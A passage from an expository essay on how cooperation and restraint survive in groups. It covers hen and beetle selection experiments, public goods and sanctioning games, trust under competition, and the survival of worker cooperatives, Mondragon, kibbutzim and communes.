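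Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Egg production improved as well:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Days survived in a year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Hens survived about twice as long and laid about 30% more eggs per day while alive, so most of the extra eggs came from longer survival. Muir also kept a line of unselected hens in single cages, where they had no companions to peck them. Their mortality was 9.1%, about the same as that of the selected hens in shared cages. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. In Boyd and colleagues' model, a helpful norm took centuries to spread, partly because few groups died out in any given year, whereas Muir could reject as many families as he liked in every generation.

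The experiment doesn't directly compare selecting cages with selecting individual hens, because the control line was not selected. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* describes a former commercial line that provides some evidence on individual selection. Over more than 20 years of selection for production, these hens came to lay many more eggs, but deaths from aggression and related behaviour rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks. This fits the worry about bullies, though the two lines differed in more than how breeders selected them.

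Experiments with other species directly compared selecting groups with selecting individuals. *The prospects of selection* describes how Michael Wade selected flour beetles for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups worked in both directions, even though he had put the groups together at random, but selecting individuals did not work. Charles Goodnight got a similar result for leaf area in the plant *Arabidopsis*, which responded to selection on groups but not on individual plants. Both traits depended partly on an individual's neighbours.

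Muir's experiment shows that peaceful groups of hens can be far more productive, but not that peaceful hens can survive among aggressive ones. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper on behaviour, compared the selected hens with an unselected line and a commercial strain, but each cage held only one stock. A single aggressive hen might still do well in a cage of peaceful ones, as a rapacious virus does among prudent viruses.

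### Who keeps the groups apart

In most of these experiments, people created the conditions that let restraint win. Chuang and colleagues diluted the cells and reformed the groups after every round, Bachmann and colleagues used oil to keep rivals out, and Muir decided which families could breed. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* adds another condition to small groups, relatedness and little migration: survivors of a failed group should not breed in a new one. It notes that most biologists think these conditions seldom occur together in nature.

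The experiments don't show how often these conditions occur in nature. Some parts of the set-up have natural counterparts. Rabbers and colleagues note that many microbes live in separate patches of food and go through cycles of feast and famine. But Chuang and colleagues point out that an occasional bottleneck is not enough, because varied new groups have to keep forming.

People can protect restraint with rules. The fishermen of Swan's Island got the state to enforce a trap limit in their waters, whereas prudent viruses can't limit what a rapacious one does in their well. But people have to pay for the monitoring themselves, while Muir did the monitoring for his hens.

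People can also change their behaviour much faster than microbes. Free riding starts in a culture of enzyme-making viruses only when a mutant appears, but any member of a human group can start at any time, and others can copy him without waiting for a new generation.

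## Laboratory experiments with people

Economists can observe free riding spread in the laboratory in about an hour. They usually have students play a public goods game anonymously on networked computers, for real money, over ten or more rounds. Players tend to contribute a moderate share of their endowment at first and then give less and less. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) ran one version in Paris for *The origins of human prosociality*. Each player received €10 a round and shared a pot with one other player, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5. The median contribution fell from around €2 in the first round to well below €1 in the nineteenth and last.

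In a 1988 experiment by the economist James Andreoni, players who had seen contributions fall gave more again when they started with a new group. This is hard to explain if contributions fall because players learn that they earn more by withholding. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute the decline to people who will contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than the others. Suppose everyone starts by giving 10 of their 20 tokens and then gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. Contributions fall to 8, then 6.4, and reach 1.3 in the tenth round, even though nobody set out to free ride. Cooperation eroded in similarly small steps in Efferson and colleagues' model of pairs.

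### Punishment and talk

Punishment can stop contributions from declining. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players see what the others had contributed and then pay to reduce the others' earnings. Players punished free riders heavily, even though they gained nothing material from it. The further a player's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished that player. Contributions rose as a result. Second-order free riding, in which players leave the cost of punishing to others, undermines punishment in many models but did not do so here.

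But punishment also reduces a group's earnings. In a common version of the game, each token a player spends on punishment takes three from the target, so the group loses four. Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, note that these costs usually outweigh the gains from extra cooperation, so players earn less on average when punishment is allowed. Lower earnings make it harder for a group to outgrow others, even if its members contribute a lot.

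Talking costs players much less than fining each other. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested communication and sanctions on a common-pool resource. Talking reduced overuse even when nobody could enforce the players' agreements. The researchers were challenging the view that people can't make credible promises without an outside enforcer. Sanctions without talk worked less well, because players spent much of what they gained on fining each other. The groups that did best discussed a plan and then chose to have sanctions, which they seldom had to use.

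### Two communities side by side

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would choose to live under sanctions if they could live without them. They divided 84 participants into seven populations of 12, who played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between a community with sanctions and one without. The members of each community then played a public goods game among themselves, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6.

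Every player then received another 20 tokens. In the sanctioning community, players saw what each member had contributed and could then spend these tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment cost the target three. Before choosing a community for the next round, players saw the average contributions and earnings in both.

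A community in which everybody contributes everything earns each member 52 tokens a round, and one in which nobody contributes earns each member 40. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, give the original results alongside those of their own replication:

| | Sanctions, first round | No sanctions, first round | Sanctions, last round | No sanctions, last round |
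|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players | 37% | 63% | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution | 13.0 | 7.2 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings | 39.2 | 44.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |

At first, members of the sanctioning community contributed almost twice as much as the others but earned less, and even less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed. Without punishment, their contributions of 13.0 tokens would have earned them 47.8 tokens each, but punishment reduced this by about 8.6 tokens. (Rewards don't change the average, because one player gains what another gives up.) By the last round, the loss from punishment had fallen to about 0.2 tokens per member.

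Punished players tended to contribute more in the next round, and only about 22% of the high contributors did the punishing. As contributions rose, there was less to punish. In the first few rounds, members of the sanctioning community earned an average of 36.7 tokens, while players in the other community earned 42.6. After round five, the averages were 47.1 and 41.4. Players could see this difference on their screens, and most of those outside the sanctioning community joined it. Meanwhile, free riders in the other community had fewer and fewer contributions to benefit from.

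This success could also have attracted free riders. Suppose all 12 players are in the sanctioning community and 11 of them contribute everything. The twelfth gains 17.3 tokens by contributing nothing. The others can make this unprofitable by spending six punishment tokens, just over half a token each, to take 18 tokens from that player. Newcomers seem to have understood the threat. By the end, 78 of the 84 players were in the sanctioning community and contributed nearly everything, so most of those who had started outside it must have changed their behaviour.

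Six players remained in the community without sanctions in the last round, so Gürerk and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they say it became "fully depopulated".

### Seven more laboratories

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 participants in each of seven European cities, using the original software and instructions. The table shows the last round. The final column is the difference between what members' contributions alone would have earned them and what they actually earned.

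| | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without sanctions | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 1.8 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 | 1.9 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 | 1.1 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 | 0.7 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 | 5.0 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 | 1.6 |
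| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 | 6.0 |

Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Oxford and Warsaw failed because the difference in earnings was not statistically significant, and Oxford also failed because too few players chose sanctions. In both cities, members were still losing five or six tokens each to punishment in the last round, when it could no longer improve anyone's behaviour. Warsaw's players contributed almost as much as Utrecht's but kept less of the proceeds. The advantage of sanctions therefore depends on members needing less punishment over time.

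The early aversion to sanctions did not replicate. Between 53% and 69% of players chose the sanctioning community in the first round, compared with 37% in the original experiment, so fewer players were left to join it later. In all seven cities, its members still earned less than the other players at first.

The replication makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke of one small sample. But it used only one set of costs and group sizes, and it compared sanctions by fellow players only with no sanctions. Lo Iacono and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the sanctioning system would do against a central authority, a reputation system or a community that expels free riders.

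### Groups that take each other's money

The two communities in these experiments competed only for members, but Puurtinen and Mappes made groups compete for money. They had 192 Finnish students play the doubling game in groups of four and gave each student 20 units per round. Each student played ten ordinary rounds and ten rounds with a contest, in which the experimenters paired groups at random and compared their total earnings. The group that earned more gained twice the difference, the other group lost the same amount, and members shared the gain or loss equally.

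Contributing a unit still costs a player 0.5 units within the group, but the contest earns the player 0.5 back. Players therefore earn the same whatever they contribute, while the rest of their group gains and their rivals lose. If one group contributes everything and its rival nothing, each contributor ends the round with 80 units and each rival 20 units in debt.

Students earned an average of 333 units in the ten rounds with a contest and 251 in the ten without. Since transfers between groups cancel out, students must have contributed about 13.3 of their 20 units per round with the contest and 5.1 without it. Contributions stayed nearly constant with the contest but declined without it. Fear of later retaliation can't explain this, because the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. Students also reported more anger (14 points on a 100-point scale) at members who gave less than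 they did, and slightly more guilt when they earned more than their companions.

Competition made these students richer overall, whereas in Rebers and Koopmans's game everyone ended up poorer when both groups cooperated fully. Contributions in this game created wealth as well as deciding who got it. But Puurtinen and Mappes made the competition just strong enough that free riding earned no more than contributing. Their results show that many people contribute when it costs them nothing, but they don't show that competition outside the laboratory is often this strong.

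### Trust and competition between firms

In half of the sessions run by Francois and colleagues, a pair received its share of the pot only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair. When everyone contributes all €10, each player gets €15. If one player gives €9 instead, his pair gets nothing from the pot, and he ends up with only the €1 he kept. Each player therefore does best by matching what the others give, even if that is nothing. Good and bad norms can both be stable, as in Boyd and Richerson's models.

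In the Paris contest, the median contribution started just below €5, soon rose above €6 and stayed there until the last round. Afterwards, 67% of these players gave a trusting answer when asked whether people can generally be trusted, compared with 51% of those who had played without a contest.

Players got new partners and rivals in every round of the contest, which helps to explain the difference. Those who happened to meet generous partners became more trusting, and so did those who met generous rivals, even though a rival's generosity could only cost a player money. It seems more likely that players had learned something about how cooperative people are in general than that they were grateful, since gratitude would explain only the effect of partners.

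Companies also compete as groups, and Francois and colleagues looked for the same effect there in three sets of data:

- Among 614 American workers surveyed in 2004, trust was more common in industries where the 50 largest firms had a smaller share of sales. If that share was 10 percentage points smaller, about 2 percentage points more workers said that people can be trusted.
- From the 1970s, American states lifted restrictions on banks at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust began to rise about four years after a state's reform, by an estimated 1.6 percentage points a year.
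- A German survey questioned the same workers several years apart. Those who moved to more competitive industries tended to become more trusting, and those who moved to less competitive ones tended to become less so. Higher pay doesn't explain this, and people whose trust had been rising were no more likely to make such a move.

The German data are the most convincing, because they compare people with their own earlier answers. The banking reforms could have affected trust in other ways, for example if easier credit made people more optimistic. All three data sets record answers to a survey question, not whether employees help each other at work. They also don't show whether firms with trusting employees outlast their rivals.

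Competition inside a group can make people less cooperative. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* (Liu, Lin and Xin, 2014), acquaintances played an investment game. They trusted others more when competing either within or between groups, but were less trustworthy when competing with members of their own group. *Competition and prosociality* (Grosch, Ibañez and Viceisza, 2017), a field experiment in Ghana, found that competitive bonuses for individual workers could make them less cooperative in later tasks. A firm that makes its employees compete with one another may therefore lose the cooperation that competition with other firms would encourage. Researchers still disagree about the overall effect of markets. According to *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* (2026), whether competition supports or erodes prosocial behaviour depends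 on the institutions around it.

### Voting on behalf of later groups

In all these games, contributors help people who might help them in return or whose success they share, but people who leave fish for a later generation get nothing back. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studies this problem with a game in which five players share a pool of 100 units and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five players; otherwise, every later group gets nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another one follows.

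When players decided individually, 68% of them took a fair share of 10 units or less, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that went on to a second group, only four had a full pool for the second group, two for the third, and none for the fourth.

In other games, each player proposed an amount and everyone took the median proposal. All 20 of these pools lasted for the whole game. A rough explanation is that the pool needs fewer restrained players to survive under this voting rule. If restrained players choose exactly 10 units and greedy players choose more, three restrained players out of five are enough, whereas all five must be restrained when players decide individually.

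| | Pool survives if 68% of players are restrained | Pool survives if 88% of players are restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides individually | 15% | 53% |
| Everyone takes the median proposal | 81% | 99% |

The 88% is the share of restrained players that Hauser and colleagues observed under voting. Most of the improvement in this calculation comes from the voting rule itself, which would raise the pool's chances from 15% to 81% even if players behaved as before. The rest comes from players showing more restraint under the rule, probably because they no longer fear that others will take what they leave.

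The vote has to bind everyone to protect the pool reliably. In another version of the experiment, three of the five players voted and the other two took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated long games by drawing at random from the players' actual decisions. Full pools survived for 15 generations in 84% of the simulations when the vote bound everyone, but in only 1.5% when it bound three players. The two unbound players resemble a rival who can take from a restrained group's resource.

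Voting also worked, though less reliably, when players could take only 40 or 30 units in total. Each 10-unit reduction lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. But a vote only carries out what the majority wants, and five selfish players would vote to take everything. These groups also didn't have to compete with a greedier rival, and neither did the fishing village of Alanya.

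### When players punish contributors

Both majorities and the people who punish are more cooperative in some places than in others. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member. In one version, players could also assign each other deduction points, each of which cost the punisher one token and the target three.

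Players in every city punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities, players also often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. Countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law had more of it.

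Average contributions across cities ranged from 29% to 90% of the endowment with punishment, but only from about 25% to 58% without it. In some cities, punishment did not raise contributions.

The game's payoffs may explain this. A player who withholds all 20 tokens gains 12, and four deduction points are enough to cancel that gain. But if full contributors also receive four points, withholding again earns 12 tokens more than contributing. Punishment therefore encourages cooperation only to the extent that free riders receive more of it than contributors. In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors who were punished raised their contributions less in the next round (correlation −0.87).

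Revenge seems to be part of the motive. Players didn't know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was probably a high contributor. Over the whole sample, players who had received more punishment in one round punished contributors more in the next, but this pattern was clear in only seven of the 16 cities.

A sanctioning community might therefore fail to attract anyone in a place where its members punish contributors, because they would pay for punishment without getting much cooperation. The European replications can't rule this out. But Lo Iacono and colleagues also cite a similar experiment in Turkey that broadly confirmed the original result, even though Istanbul was among the cities with more antisocial punishment. One possible explanation is that people who choose to join a sanctioning community may be more willing to accept its punishments than the players in Herrmann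 and colleagues' experiment, who had the rules imposed on them.

### When cohesion makes both sides poorer

Even when members punish only those who let the group down, the outcome depends on what they make each other contribute to. Suppose two groups of four compete for a prize worth 100 to each member of the winning group. Each member can spend money on the contest, and a group's probability of winning is its share of the total spending. Members of a selfish group each spend the amount that is best for themselves, while members of a cohesive group spend the amount that is best for the group and split the cost equally.

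| | Group A spends | Group B spends | Each member of A expects | Each member of B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups are selfish | 25 | 25 | 43.75 | 43.75 |
| Only A is cohesive | 64 | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| Both groups are cohesive | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

The cohesive group beats the selfish one 80% of the time. But when both groups are cohesive, each wins half the time, as it would if both were selfish, and spends four times as much because its members no longer free ride. The groups are then in a social dilemma with each other.

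Real players spend even more than this reasoning suggests. In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010), the economist Klaus Abbink and colleagues had groups of four compete for a prize in this way. Theory predicts the same spending whether or not members can punish each other. Towards the end of the experiment, groups without punishment lost 257% of the predicted amount. Groups whose members could punish each other lost 869%, because players who spent little on the contest faced punishment from their teammates.

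Sanctions made these groups poorer, although they had helped the sanctioning communities in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment prosper. Members of those communities used sanctions to enforce contributions that created wealth, whereas members of these groups used them to enforce spending on a fight over a fixed prize. A group that can discipline its members has an advantage in both kinds of competition, but only the first kind leaves people better off overall.

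### Groups that cannot go bankrupt

Players in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment began with 1,000 tokens each, so that hardly anyone could go bankrupt. They also received 40 tokens a round, however badly their community did. On average, members of the sanctioning community earned about 6 tokens less per round than members of the other community in the early rounds, and about 6 more in the later ones. At those averages, they needed until roughly the tenth round to make up their losses, so a ten-round experiment might have ended in a draw.

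The delay did no harm in the laboratory, because the members could absorb the early losses. A new cooperative or village that punished its members this heavily might run out of money, or lose its best people, before the benefits arrived. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people move to a community with working sanctions once they can see that moving pays, but it provides little evidence on whether such a community would survive that long.

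In Hauser and colleagues' game, a group that exhausts the resource keeps its earnings, and only later groups bear the loss. The fishermen of Alanya had a stronger reason for restraint because they expected to keep fishing the same waters. The game may therefore underestimate how much restraint people show when overuse would ruin them too.

In *Human cooperation by lethal group competition* (2013), Egas, Kats and colleagues eliminated the weakest groups from the experiment. Cooperation within groups lasted under this threat. They argue that earlier contests had no lasting effect because groups were competing for luxuries rather than survival. That claim conflicts somewhat with the steady contributions Puurtinen and Mappes found, although ten rounds may be too few to tell whether an effect lasts.

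The experimenters decided in advance that the weakest groups would be eliminated. Their result shows how people respond when failure means elimination, but not how often selfish groups fail outside the laboratory. Many survive because they have savings, a powerful ally or no serious rival. Elimination is also much milder in a laboratory, where a player loses only the chance to earn more that day.

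## Cooperative firms, communes and managed commons

Francois and colleagues' workplace data didn't show whether firms with trusting employees last longer than their rivals. Worker cooperatives, which their employees own and run, offer a more direct test, because they compete for customers with investor-owned firms and, unlike groups in a laboratory, can go bankrupt. Members usually have one vote each and share the profits, so they face the temptation to work less than their colleagues or to pay themselves too much.

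### Cooperatives in Uruguay

*Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín, 2013) used social security records to follow firms that opened in Uruguay between early 1997 and July 2009. It covered 112 industries that each had at least one cooperative. To exclude cooperatives in name only, Burdín counted a cooperative only if it started with at most one hired employee for every five members. This left 223 cooperatives among 29,125 firms. By the end of the study, 40% of the cooperatives and 53% of the ordinary firms had closed.

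The raw comparison is unfair to ordinary firms. Uruguayan law requires a cooperative to have at least six members, while 84% of ordinary firms start with fewer than six workers, and very small firms fail more often. Burdín therefore compared hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that a firm closes at a given age if it has survived until then. In his main model, the hazard at age *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁ × coop + *β*₂*X*)

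where *h*₀ describes how the risk changes as firms get older, "coop" is 1 for a cooperative and 0 for any other firm, and *X* stands for the firm's initial size, average wage, industry and founding year. Being a cooperative multiplies the hazard by exp(*β*₁). In services, for example, *β*₁ is −0.619, which makes the hazard 46% lower.

| Firms compared | Hazard for cooperatives |
|---|---|
| All firms | 25% lower |
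| All except construction and retail | 24% lower |
| Services | 46% lower |
| Manufacturing | No significant difference |
| Transport | No significant difference |
| Firms that started with at least six workers, allowing for taxes | 29% lower |

If 10% of ordinary firms closed every year, 35% would still be open after ten years. With a 29% lower hazard of closure, 47% of cooperatives would still be open.

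Uruguayan cooperatives don't pay the employer's payroll tax for their members. Allowing for this made their advantage smaller but didn't remove it. The records don't include the reason for a closure, so a successful firm that merged with another could count as a failure, though Burdín thinks this was rare.

He links the advantage to stable employment. Cooperatives changed the size of their workforce less than ordinary firms did, but their pay varied more. This fits a form of restraint in which members accept less pay in a bad year so that nobody loses a job and the firm keeps its experienced workers. The cooperatives' advantage was in lasting longer, since among the firms that survived, employment grew faster in ordinary firms.

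### Better firms or better starts?

Founders of cooperatives may differ from other founders in ways Burdín's data don't record. Ten people who each bring €5,000 and several years of experience have a better start than one person with €5,000, whatever rules they adopt.

*Entry resources and the survival of worker‐owned firms* (Mirabel, 2025) compared the survival of cooperatives and ordinary firms in six cohorts of French firms. Cooperatives survived longer, but most of the difference disappeared when they were matched with ordinary firms that had started with similar capital, size and founders. A significant advantage remained in industries that need little capital or specialised knowledge. After five years, cooperatives and ordinary firms were in similar economic health.

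This seriously challenges earlier studies, including Burdín's, which controlled for initial size and wages but not for the founders' savings or experience. Cooperative rules may still be useful, however, if they help founders gather more resources in the first place, as Mirabel suggests they may. If ten people will pool their savings only when each gets a vote, comparing their firm with an equally well-funded rival leaves out the vote's effect on how much they raised.

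Productivity comparisons have a similar problem, because people who want a say in how their workplace runs may be better workers to begin with. *What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, an international review by the economist Virginie Pérotin, concludes that cooperatives are more productive than conventional businesses and organise production more efficiently. A literature review in the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Promote Ownership by Workers for Economic Recovery (POWER) Act* (2025) is more cautious, finding equal or higher productivity and fairly good evidence that the gain depends on combining ownership with training, shared information and a say in decisions.

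A small employee ownership stake may also help firms survive. *Does Employee Ownership Enhance Firm Survival?* followed all American public companies from 1988 to 2001. Those whose employees owned at least 5% were 76% as likely to disappear as the others, and higher productivity or financial strength didn't explain the difference. But employees with 5% of the shares can't outvote the other owners, so this is only weak evidence about firms that workers control.

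### Why there are so few

Cooperatives are rare, which is odd if they survive at least as well as other firms. They made up less than 1% of the firms in Burdín's sample. *2025 State of the Sector* (2026), a count of worker cooperatives and other democratic workplaces in the United States, lists 139 in New York and 125 in California, the two states with the most. According to NCBA CLUSA, an American association of cooperatives, the number of such firms is still growing, but much more slowly than just after the pandemic. These counts don't show how long the firms last, because growth depends on both openings and closures.

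Olsen (2013) argues in *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* that worker cooperatives must be rare because few are formed. One obstacle is that a founder with a good idea earns less by sharing it. If a new business makes €100,000 a year after paying wages, a sole owner keeps all of it, while a founder who shares equally with nine colleagues gets €10,000. Founding a cooperative is also a social dilemma, because someone has to spend months finding premises and customers for the benefit of everyone who joins later.

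Finance is another obstacle. Most workers have little money to invest, and if they put all of it into their employer, they could lose their job and their savings together. Lenders have reason to worry that members will vote themselves high wages instead of repaying a loan. These problems are worst where a firm needs expensive equipment. Mirabel (2025), in *Do sunk costs nip worker-owned firms in the bud?*, found that French manufacturing cooperatives are most likely to start where workers' skills are the main unrecoverable cost and firms need hardly any equipment that they couldn't resell. This may help explain why Burdín found an advantage in services but not in manufacturing.

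Workers could avoid some of these obstacles by buying an existing firm, which is why Olsen regards his explanation as incomplete. But they rarely do. Only 11% of the Uruguayan cooperatives active in 2009 had started as ordinary firms. *Worker takeovers* (Dean, 2024) describes how employees in many countries have taken over failed firms to save their jobs. The owner of a profitable firm can usually sell to someone with more money than the workers have.

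Even without special obstacles, a rare type of firm can stay rare for a long time. In Uruguay, the number of cooperatives that opened in an average year was about 10% of the number already operating, and 7% closed. For ordinary firms, both rates were 11%. At those rates, the number of cooperatives grows by 3% a year while the number of ordinary firms stays the same, and cooperatives would need about 80 years to go from 1% of firms to 10%.

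### Members who will leave

The best-known argument that cooperatives should fail is that they will invest too little. The economists Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich developed it around 1970 for Yugoslavia, where workers shared the profits of firms they didn't own. A worker who votes to spend profits on a new machine benefits only while he stays at the firm, because he can't sell his share of the machine or take it with him when he leaves.

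Suppose a member can either take €1,000 of profit as pay or leave it in the firm. At the bank, the money earns 5% a year and he can withdraw it whenever he likes. In the firm, it earns a return *r* for the *T* years until he leaves, and then he loses it. With a bank rate of *i*, he prefers to reinvest only if

*r* > *i*/(1 − (1 + *i*)^−*T*)

| Years until the member leaves | Return needed |
|---|---|
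| 3 | 36.7% |
| 5 | 23.1% |
| 10 | 13.0% |
| 20 | 8.0% |
| 30 | 6.5% |

An investor who can sell his shares needs only a 5% return. If most members expect to leave within ten years, they will vote down projects that would make the firm richer. The firm therefore doesn't gain the compounding advantage of thrift, even if every member saves his extra pay at the bank.

Burdín notes that the argument doesn't apply where departing members can sell their shares at a price that reflects future profits. But markets for such shares are rare, and fewer than 10% of Uruguayan cooperatives have individual shares. Most of these cooperatives should therefore invest too little, yet they survive better than other firms. They may still underinvest, which would fit the slower growth of the survivors, but this doesn't seem to make them fail.

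Many cooperatives limit the problem with indivisible reserves, which are profits that the firm must keep and members can never divide among themselves. French law makes worker cooperatives keep at least 16% of their earnings. Members who plan to leave soon can't vote to pay themselves this money. Pérotin's review reports that cooperatives retain a larger share of their profits than other businesses, the opposite of what one would expect from Furubotn and Pejovich's argument. Where the law requires cooperatives to retain profits, though, high retention shows that the rule works but doesn't show that members want to invest.

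Indivisible reserves also give members less reason to sell a successful cooperative. Suppose an investor offers €2 million for a firm owned by 20 members. If they can split the money equally, each gets €100,000 for ending the cooperative. If the money has to go to other cooperatives, as French law requires for any surplus when a cooperative closes, they have no such financial reason to sell.

A cooperative can also gradually turn into an ordinary firm. Suppose ten members earn €60,000 each, and an extra worker would bring in €50,000. Admitting the worker as an equal member would lower everyone's income to about €59,100, while hiring the worker for €40,000 would raise the members' income to €61,000 each. If they keep hiring instead of admitting members, they become a small group of owners with many employees. Uruguay's limit on hired workers restrains this, and Burdín's results hardly changed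 when he left out cooperatives that had exceeded the limit on average over their lifetimes.

### Mondragon and the failure of Fagor

The Mondragon group in Spain's Basque Country is the most prominent attempt to solve these problems together. It began in 1956 with a small factory and grew into a network of cooperatives with its own bank, schools and research centres. According to *Scale, Scope and Survival*, a comparison of cooperative and capitalist firms, the group produced 8% of Basque industrial value added in 2008.

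A Mondragon cooperative puts part of its profits in a permanent reserve and credits another part to accounts in the members' names. The firm can invest the money in these accounts, but members get it back when they leave or retire. In the example above, a member with an account no longer loses his €1,000 after *T* years, so he needs a return of about 5% instead of 13% or 23%. The cooperatives also share some of their profits and losses with each other, and can move workers from a struggling firm to one that is hiring.

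In 2013 Fagor Electrodomésticos, the appliance maker that grew out of the original factory, became insolvent. It had about 5,600 workers and owed around €850 million. Fagor had borrowed to expand abroad, including to buy the French manufacturer Brandt in 2005, and then lost much of its market when Spain's housing boom ended. The other cooperatives had supported it for years but refused to put in more money. Members lost the capital in their accounts, and some also lost savings they had lent to the firm.

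Mondragon's reserves and accounts had encouraged members to invest, but couldn't ensure that they invested well. As with Carl in Blume and Easley's model, patience didn't make up for a large misjudgement. Fagor's members also lost their jobs and savings together, a risk that makes workers reluctant to invest in their employer.

The group survived, and many of Fagor's members moved to other cooperatives or took early retirement. Shared reserves had let Fagor carry on through years of losses, which helps if trade recovers but increases the total loss if it doesn't. The other cooperatives limited their own losses by refusing to give Fagor more money. This case would count as a failure in a study of firms but as a survival in a study of groups.

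### Equal pay on the kibbutz

Israel's kibbutzim shared more than cooperative firms do. Members traditionally worked without individual wages, owned property in common and received roughly equal incomes. The first kibbutz, Degania, dates from 1910, and there are now about 270. *The Limits of Equality* (2008), by the economist Ran Abramitzky, examines how kibbutzim kept talented people who could earn more elsewhere.

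Suppose five kibbutz members would earn 140, 120, 100, 80 and 60 if they left. In the kibbutz they produce the same amounts but share equally, so each gets 100. Each also values the kibbutz's houses, pool, company and security at 45. The most productive member would gain 40 in income by leaving but lose benefits he values at 45, so he stays.

If the kibbutz loses money and these benefits fall to 25, the most productive member leaves, and equal shares among the remaining four fall to 90. The member who could earn 120 would have stayed for 100 plus 25, but 90 plus 25 is too little, so she leaves too. The shares of the last three fall to 80. The next most productive member, who could earn 100, stays because 80 plus the 25 in benefits is still more. Losing two of its five members has cut the kibbutz's output by more than half.

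Something like this happened after 1985, when a government programme to stop very high inflation left many kibbutzim with debts they couldn't repay. Better-educated and more skilled members were more likely to leave. Abramitzky also found that people who joined tended to have earned less than similar people who didn't, which is why kibbutzim screened applicants. From the late 1990s, most kibbutzim began to link members' incomes to their work. Kibbutzim that were richer after the crisis, and those with a stronger socialist ideology, kept incomes more equal.

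Common property helped hold the members together because anyone who left forfeited their share. The same rule makes cooperative members reluctant to invest. It makes a group more stable while the shared wealth is large, but it gives little protection after a financial crisis.

Few kibbutzim disappeared, but most survived by giving up much of the equal sharing that had made them distinctive, so a count of surviving communities overstates how durable equal sharing was. The government and banks also helped by writing off part of their debts. The history of the kibbutzim therefore shows that equal sharing can last for generations among committed and carefully chosen members, but not that equal groups can compete successfully without support.

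### Costly rules in communes

Communes without a rich common fund need another way to keep free riders out, and demanding rules may do it. Suppose membership is worth 6 to anyone who joins, but members must follow a rule about dress, food or daily prayer. The burden of the rule is 3 for a believer, who finds it meaningful, and 8 for a free rider, so only the believer gains by joining. The rule produces nothing directly, but the remaining members can trust each other more.

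Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this idea with records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They recorded the restrictions and rituals that each commune required, such as giving up certain foods or limiting contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer. Among secular communes, the number of requirements made no clear difference, so sacrifice alone doesn't seem to be enough. Members may have to regard a sacrifice as sacred before it builds trust.

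Communes with more rules may have had more devoted founders, who would have stayed together without the rules. The correlation between rules and survival could also arise because a commune that lasts 50 years has more time to adopt rules and leave records of them.

Religious communes lasted much longer overall than secular ones. A 1973 study by Stephan and Stephan covered 143 American communes between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious communes, 63% survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. If the risk of closing was the same every year, about 4.5% of the surviving religious communes and 16% of the surviving secular ones closed annually.

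This difference seems to be weaker among modern communes. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied the survival of 454 American communes between 1995 and 2000, using directories in which communities list themselves. After they controlled for other characteristics, religion had no significant direct effect. Communes were more likely to survive if they were older, had more members or owned their land.

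The two results may be compatible. If religion helps a commune recruit members and survive its early years, comparing communes of equal size and age hides some of religion's benefit. The directories also leave out traditional monasteries and the Hutterites, a Christian group with many long-lived colonies. A commune that opened and closed before 1995 couldn't appear in the sample, so the study provides little evidence about the years when communes are most fragile.

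### Water in Valencia

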